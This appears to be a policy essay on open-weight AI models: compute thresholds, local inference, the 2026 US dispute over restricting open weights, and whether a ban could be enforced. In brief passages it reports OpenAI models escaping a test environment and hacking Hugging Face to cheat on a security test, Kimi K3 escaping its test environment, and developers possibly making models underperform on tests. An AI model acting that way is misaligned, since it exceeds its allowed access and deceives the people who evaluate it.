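Heim and Koessler accepted much of Hooker's argument. Compute predicts how well a model learns its training data, which predicts its capabilities, which predict risk, but none of these links is reliable. They called compute "a very crude proxy for risk" but thought Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. In their view, a threshold should be a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's abilities should then decide which precautions it needs, and most AI rules should not depend on compute.

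Supporters of compute thresholds argued that compute is a practical filter. A developer can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and for a given training method a company cannot reduce it without making the model worse. Capability tests are closer to what matters, but nobody can run them before a model exists, and a company can choose easy tests or make its model underperform.

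Training with more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold keeps small developers outside the rules. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a final training run at the American threshold costs about $70 million. Few companies can afford to train such a model, but anyone with a laptop can run it.

This defence largely answers the complaint about consumer hardware. Developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, so the law has to apply to them before that point. A developer about to publish a model above the threshold has the same duties whether people will run it on laptops or in data centres. Adding a hardware test would not give officials any power over copies already downloaded. Home use should instead affect how the developer tests the model before release, on the assumption that some users will remove the safeguards and that nobody will be watching them.

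The defence works less well for models below the threshold. A filter is useful only if the models it lets through are fairly harmless, or if another rule catches the harmful ones. The EU has such a rule, which lets the Commission designate a smaller model based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a dangerous model trained with 10^25 FLOP would not bring its developer under the law. That would be true even if the model ran only in data centres, but the mistake would be harder to contain on consumer hardware, where no hosting company could step in.

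Regulators could lower the thresholds as training becomes more efficient, and both the executive order and the EU Act provided for updates. Heim and Koessler argued that a lower threshold would still cover models of a given ability, but would also bring in start-ups and universities that can now afford to train them.

Later evidence counts against their expectation that later training would rarely let a model overtake others with far more pre-training. Radar Digital reports figures from Kaplan in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pre-training than o3, a model trained to reason, but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 to 149). The companies measured these results under different conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result supports the decision in Europe and California to count all training.

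### How soon home machines catch up

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, could run models equal to the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to text preserved by Longterm Wiki. Epoch compared models that fit on one consumer card with the best models overall on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), MMLU-Pro (questions across many academic subjects), the Artificial Analysis index (a combination of several tests) and LMArena (a ranking based on users' votes).

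For the RTX 5090, Epoch considered models with up to 40 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model of that size would take up 80 GB, so the largest models fit in the card's 32 GB only because of quantization. Epoch warned that the lag may be longer in everyday use because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* later included the estimate among the year's most popular findings.

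In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models, regardless of the hardware they need. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

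The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

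AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also cautioned that open models might not match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had shown in April 2026. Even so, its estimate directly measures what NTIA had called the policymaking runway, for one kind of risk. Commenters in 2024 had guessed that the runway was six months to a year and a half.

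AISI did not test whether GLM-5.2 could run on a home computer, and the lag it found cannot be substituted for Epoch's. Its network tests allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. A model would need two weeks to write that many at 82 tokens per second, the speed of gpt-oss-20b on Willison's MacBook, although an agent uses much of its allowance for reading, which is faster. AISI estimated that an attempt with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at the developer's advertised prices. An attacker who wanted to avoid the developer's monitoring could instead run the weights on rented servers, without owning a powerful machine.

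## The 2026 dispute over whether open weights can be restricted

About a week after AISI published its estimate in July 2026, senior US officials were threatening penalties that much of the industry saw as a danger to open weights in general. The same administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 had backed open-source AI and left Meta's Llama well placed to become the American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, according to TBPN Digest's *White House releases AI action plan shifting from safety-first to growth* (2025).

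That support had limits even in 2025, when the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to the companies on it. A listing would in effect have kept American companies from using the labs' models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

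On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open model in the world, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It was also close to the best American models. *Kimi K3*, a guide by Unsloth, which makes a program for running models locally, gives the model 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was wider on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where K3 scored 58.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 66.1. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

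US officials objected to how Moonshot had built the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale, covert distillation of American models. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Some experts, including Dean Ball, doubted that distillation explained much. Ball worked for OpenAI and so had little reason to defend a competitor.

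The accusation would have been just as serious if Moonshot had kept its weights secret. But the Chinese labs that US officials wanted to punish were also the main suppliers of strong open models, and the administration had considered action against open-source models themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, while the threat of US action remained.

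### The industry's letter

The industry had replied three days earlier with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to write. The first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after people noticed that they were missing.

Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argued that businesses can build on an open model without training their own or paying top prices for simple tasks, and can keep their data private and change suppliers. They asked the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, to avoid "premature restrictions", and to act against unlawful copying without treating all distillation as theft. They did not mention laptops or llama.cpp, and their phrase about people running models "on their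 own infrastructure" could equally refer to a company's data centre.

The signatories admitted that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Blumenthal and Hawley had said much the same to Meta in 2023. The signatories drew a different conclusion, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model.

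That same month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a security test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending real attack commands. The company instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. This supports the point about defenders, who may need a model that no provider can block. But attackers benefit from the same freedom, and Uren expected open-weight models to be capable of a similar attack soon.

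### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. Whether the weights are open makes no difference to that danger, since the worst model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models would have goals their developers did not intend. Here he thought open weights might well be riskier, because developers cannot monitor them or take them back. But he wrote that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate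 US businesses".

Amodei proposed three measures: keeping advanced chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The testing would have to be global, and he thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons. Anthropic accepted much of the letter's economic case but not its claim about defenders. Amodei feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

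The technology site Techdirt doubted Anthropic's claim that it opposed a ban on open-weight models. The headline of its article, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), continued "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Masnick argued that distillation is a way of learning from another model's answers, much as AI companies learned from other people's writing. Anthropic had itself paid a large settlement over a library of pirated books. Masnick also warned that restrictions would leave developers around the world building on non-American models.

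The charge of hypocrisy doesn't settle whether the tests are a good idea. A harder question for Amodei is what should happen to an open model that fails a test. If users can remove its safeguards, the developer may have to keep the weights private, so the test would effectively ban that model's open release. Amodei did cite research into training methods that might make open weights safer, and he wanted tests to measure how much risk open weights add.

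### Could a ban be enforced?

The AI reporter Tony Peng argued that once a developer publishes weights, people share them around the world "in minutes". He said a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. llama.cpp strengthens this argument, because people who have the weights may already own a computer that can run them.

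Hosted models are far easier to stop than open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot could not switch off copies of K3 on other people's machines, even if a government ordered it to.

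Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thought a ban on unsafe models could still work. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) called banning open models as a category "a terrible idea", but wanted to outlaw any model that failed a safety review. He argued that people would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that US law can reach all of these. He added that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws. The academic Ethan Mollick has made a narrower point, that a ban could stop companies from using or hosting a model even if individuals still ran it.

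Peng and Amodei could accept all this and still object that the people who would obey a ban worry them least. That objection matters more for some dangers than for others. MacCarthy was also concerned about accidents in ordinary use. Security researchers had reported that K3 escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems. If companies might cause such accidents by running a faulty model in good faith, a ban that only honest companies obey would prevent many of them, but it would do much less against criminals.

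### A model for a laptop and a model for a server

Both sides talk about open weights as if they were all alike, but whether a ban can work depends heavily on the size of the model. At 4.5 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs

2.8 trillion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 1.575 trillion bytes,

or 1,575 GB. Qwen3.6-27B, the model Gerganov used for small coding jobs, needs about 15 GB.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
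| Weights | 27 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Memory at 4.5 bits per weight | 15 GB | 1,575 GB |
| Actual file | 16.8 GB (quantized) | 1,560 GB (as published) |
| Download at 1 gigabit per second | About 2 minutes | About 3.5 hours |
| Suitable machine | Laptop with 32 GB of memory | Server with 2 TB of memory |

The calculated and actual sizes of K3 are almost the same because Moonshot already stores most of the weights in a 4-bit format. Quantizing LLaMA to 4 or 5 bits cut it to about a third of its original size, but doing the same to K3 saves no space.

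Stronger compression reduces the memory a model needs but makes its output differ more from the full model's. Unsloth offers a 594 GB version for llama.cpp, which uses about 1.7 bits per weight. Its first choice for the next token matches the full model's about 79% of the time. It needs 610 GB of memory, which a very well-equipped enthusiast could reach by linking a Mac Studio desktop to a second machine with 128 GB. Another volunteer's compressed versions ran on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, according to qtum in *Kimi K3 GGUF*.

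An ordinary laptop with enough storage could, in principle, read the weights from its drive as it needed them. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, which at 1.7 bits each is about 22 GB. A drive that reads 5 GB per second would need more than four seconds per token. K3 always reasons before it answers, so a 2,000-token reply would take around two and a half hours. Someone with one important question might accept that wait, but it would be too slow for an automated hacking campaign.

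Local inference therefore settles the dispute for small models. A government cannot stop people from privately running a model like Qwen3.6-27B, because many already have it on their computers and it needs no outside service. The government could only make new copies harder to find.

For models as large as K3, MacCarthy and Mollick have the better argument, because most people who want to use K3 need someone else's servers. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven companies were already offering the model when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The licence is also a legal weak point, because a hosting business whose group takes in more than $20 million in a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, large US hosts could not sign that agreement, even without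 a ban on the weights.

MacCarthy's argument is weaker for download sites, because LLaMA spread by BitTorrent in 2023 without a central site. Its four sizes total about 236 GB at 16 bits per weight, so K3 is less than seven times as large as a package that volunteers have already shared. Closing a site would inconvenience honest users most. Cloud servers are easier to control, but only where the law applies, and MacCarthy acknowledged that facilities outside US jurisdiction were the real problem. He proposed cooperating with China, whose government was reportedly considering its own export controls on open weights.

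Even a well-enforced ban on large models may only delay the spread of their capabilities. If small models keep catching up as they have, home computers will eventually run a model as capable as K3.

### Waiting until harm appears

The blogger Scott Alexander expected open weights to prove unsustainable but thought it was too soon to act. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that the public resists preparing for a disaster and then reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first one. He concluded that safety advocates should use their limited political influence only on dangers where it would be too late to act after the first disaster. He included a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

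He did not think criminal hacking belonged there. Attacks using open models might cost billions of dollars, but governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. Biological terrorism frightened him more. Still, most such attackers are incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list of incidents killed no one. AI would make these attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so he expected a small attack to provoke a ban before a huge one became possible. Waiting would also give supporters of open weights a chance to prove him wrong. He valued that chance because an open model is the only kind a user can really own.

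Alexander conceded a strong counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempts between the twofold stage and the thousandfold stage, in which case the first warning would be a catastrophe. He replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough to act. His first claim is a guess about how terrorists will behave, and his second assumes that damage from hacking would lead governments to restrict biological knowledge in models too.

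His plan also depends on a ban being useful after an attack. A government could then stop new releases and order American cloud companies to drop the model responsible, which would take a model like K3 away from most of its users. But if the attacker had used a model that fits on a laptop, everyone who wanted a copy would already have one before the ban.

### Who owns the main download site

Most people don't get their models through BitTorrent. A llama.cpp user can type the name of a Hugging Face model, and the program downloads and runs it. The site holds more than 3 million models, so its owner has considerable influence over which models people find and how easily they can install them.

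The team behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026. On 3 September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. The second promise matters for llama.cpp, which became popular because it ran without an Nvidia card. Its code is open source, so other developers could continue it if Nvidia neglected it, but they would find it harder to replace the Hugging Face site, which 18 million people use.

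The US Justice Department is examining Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. Officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt competitors, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The inquiry is about competition, but having so much model distribution on one site would also make a ban on open weights easier to enforce, since one order to Hugging Face would affect most people looking for a model. The government would not need the sale to go through to issue that order, because Hugging Face is already an American company.

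### The legal position in December 2026

The United States has no general ban on open weights. In November 2026, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. EU and US state laws based on training compute can apply to developers whether or not they publish their weights.

The federal government also reviews some models before release, under an executive order that President Trump signed in June. On 4 August officials told AI companies that they wanted to review closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities but would exempt American open-weight models, as Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Chinese open-weight models were exempt too, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI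 models*. The reviews are officially voluntary, but MacCarthy thought companies could not safely refuse, because the government might respond with export controls or some other measure.

The White House did not explain the exemption. Tech Brew suggested that a review might seem pointless if anyone could download the weights and remove the safeguards. MacCarthy described a case in which a researcher asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. He did not say whether the instructions would have worked. But he thought removable safeguards were no reason to skip the review, since people can sometimes remove those of closed models too. Reviewers could also test an open model with its safeguards removed, which would show what it can do without them.

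The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were already considering extending the reviews to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that an open model that made a leap in ability might also face review later. On 13 August, MacCarthy still described open weights as excluded. It is uncertain whether they remain excluded in December, because the White House chose not to publish the rules and the firm reports about them date from August.

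Since then the administration has also sought promises from companies. In late September six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which publish open weights, but not Moonshot or any other Chinese developer. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.
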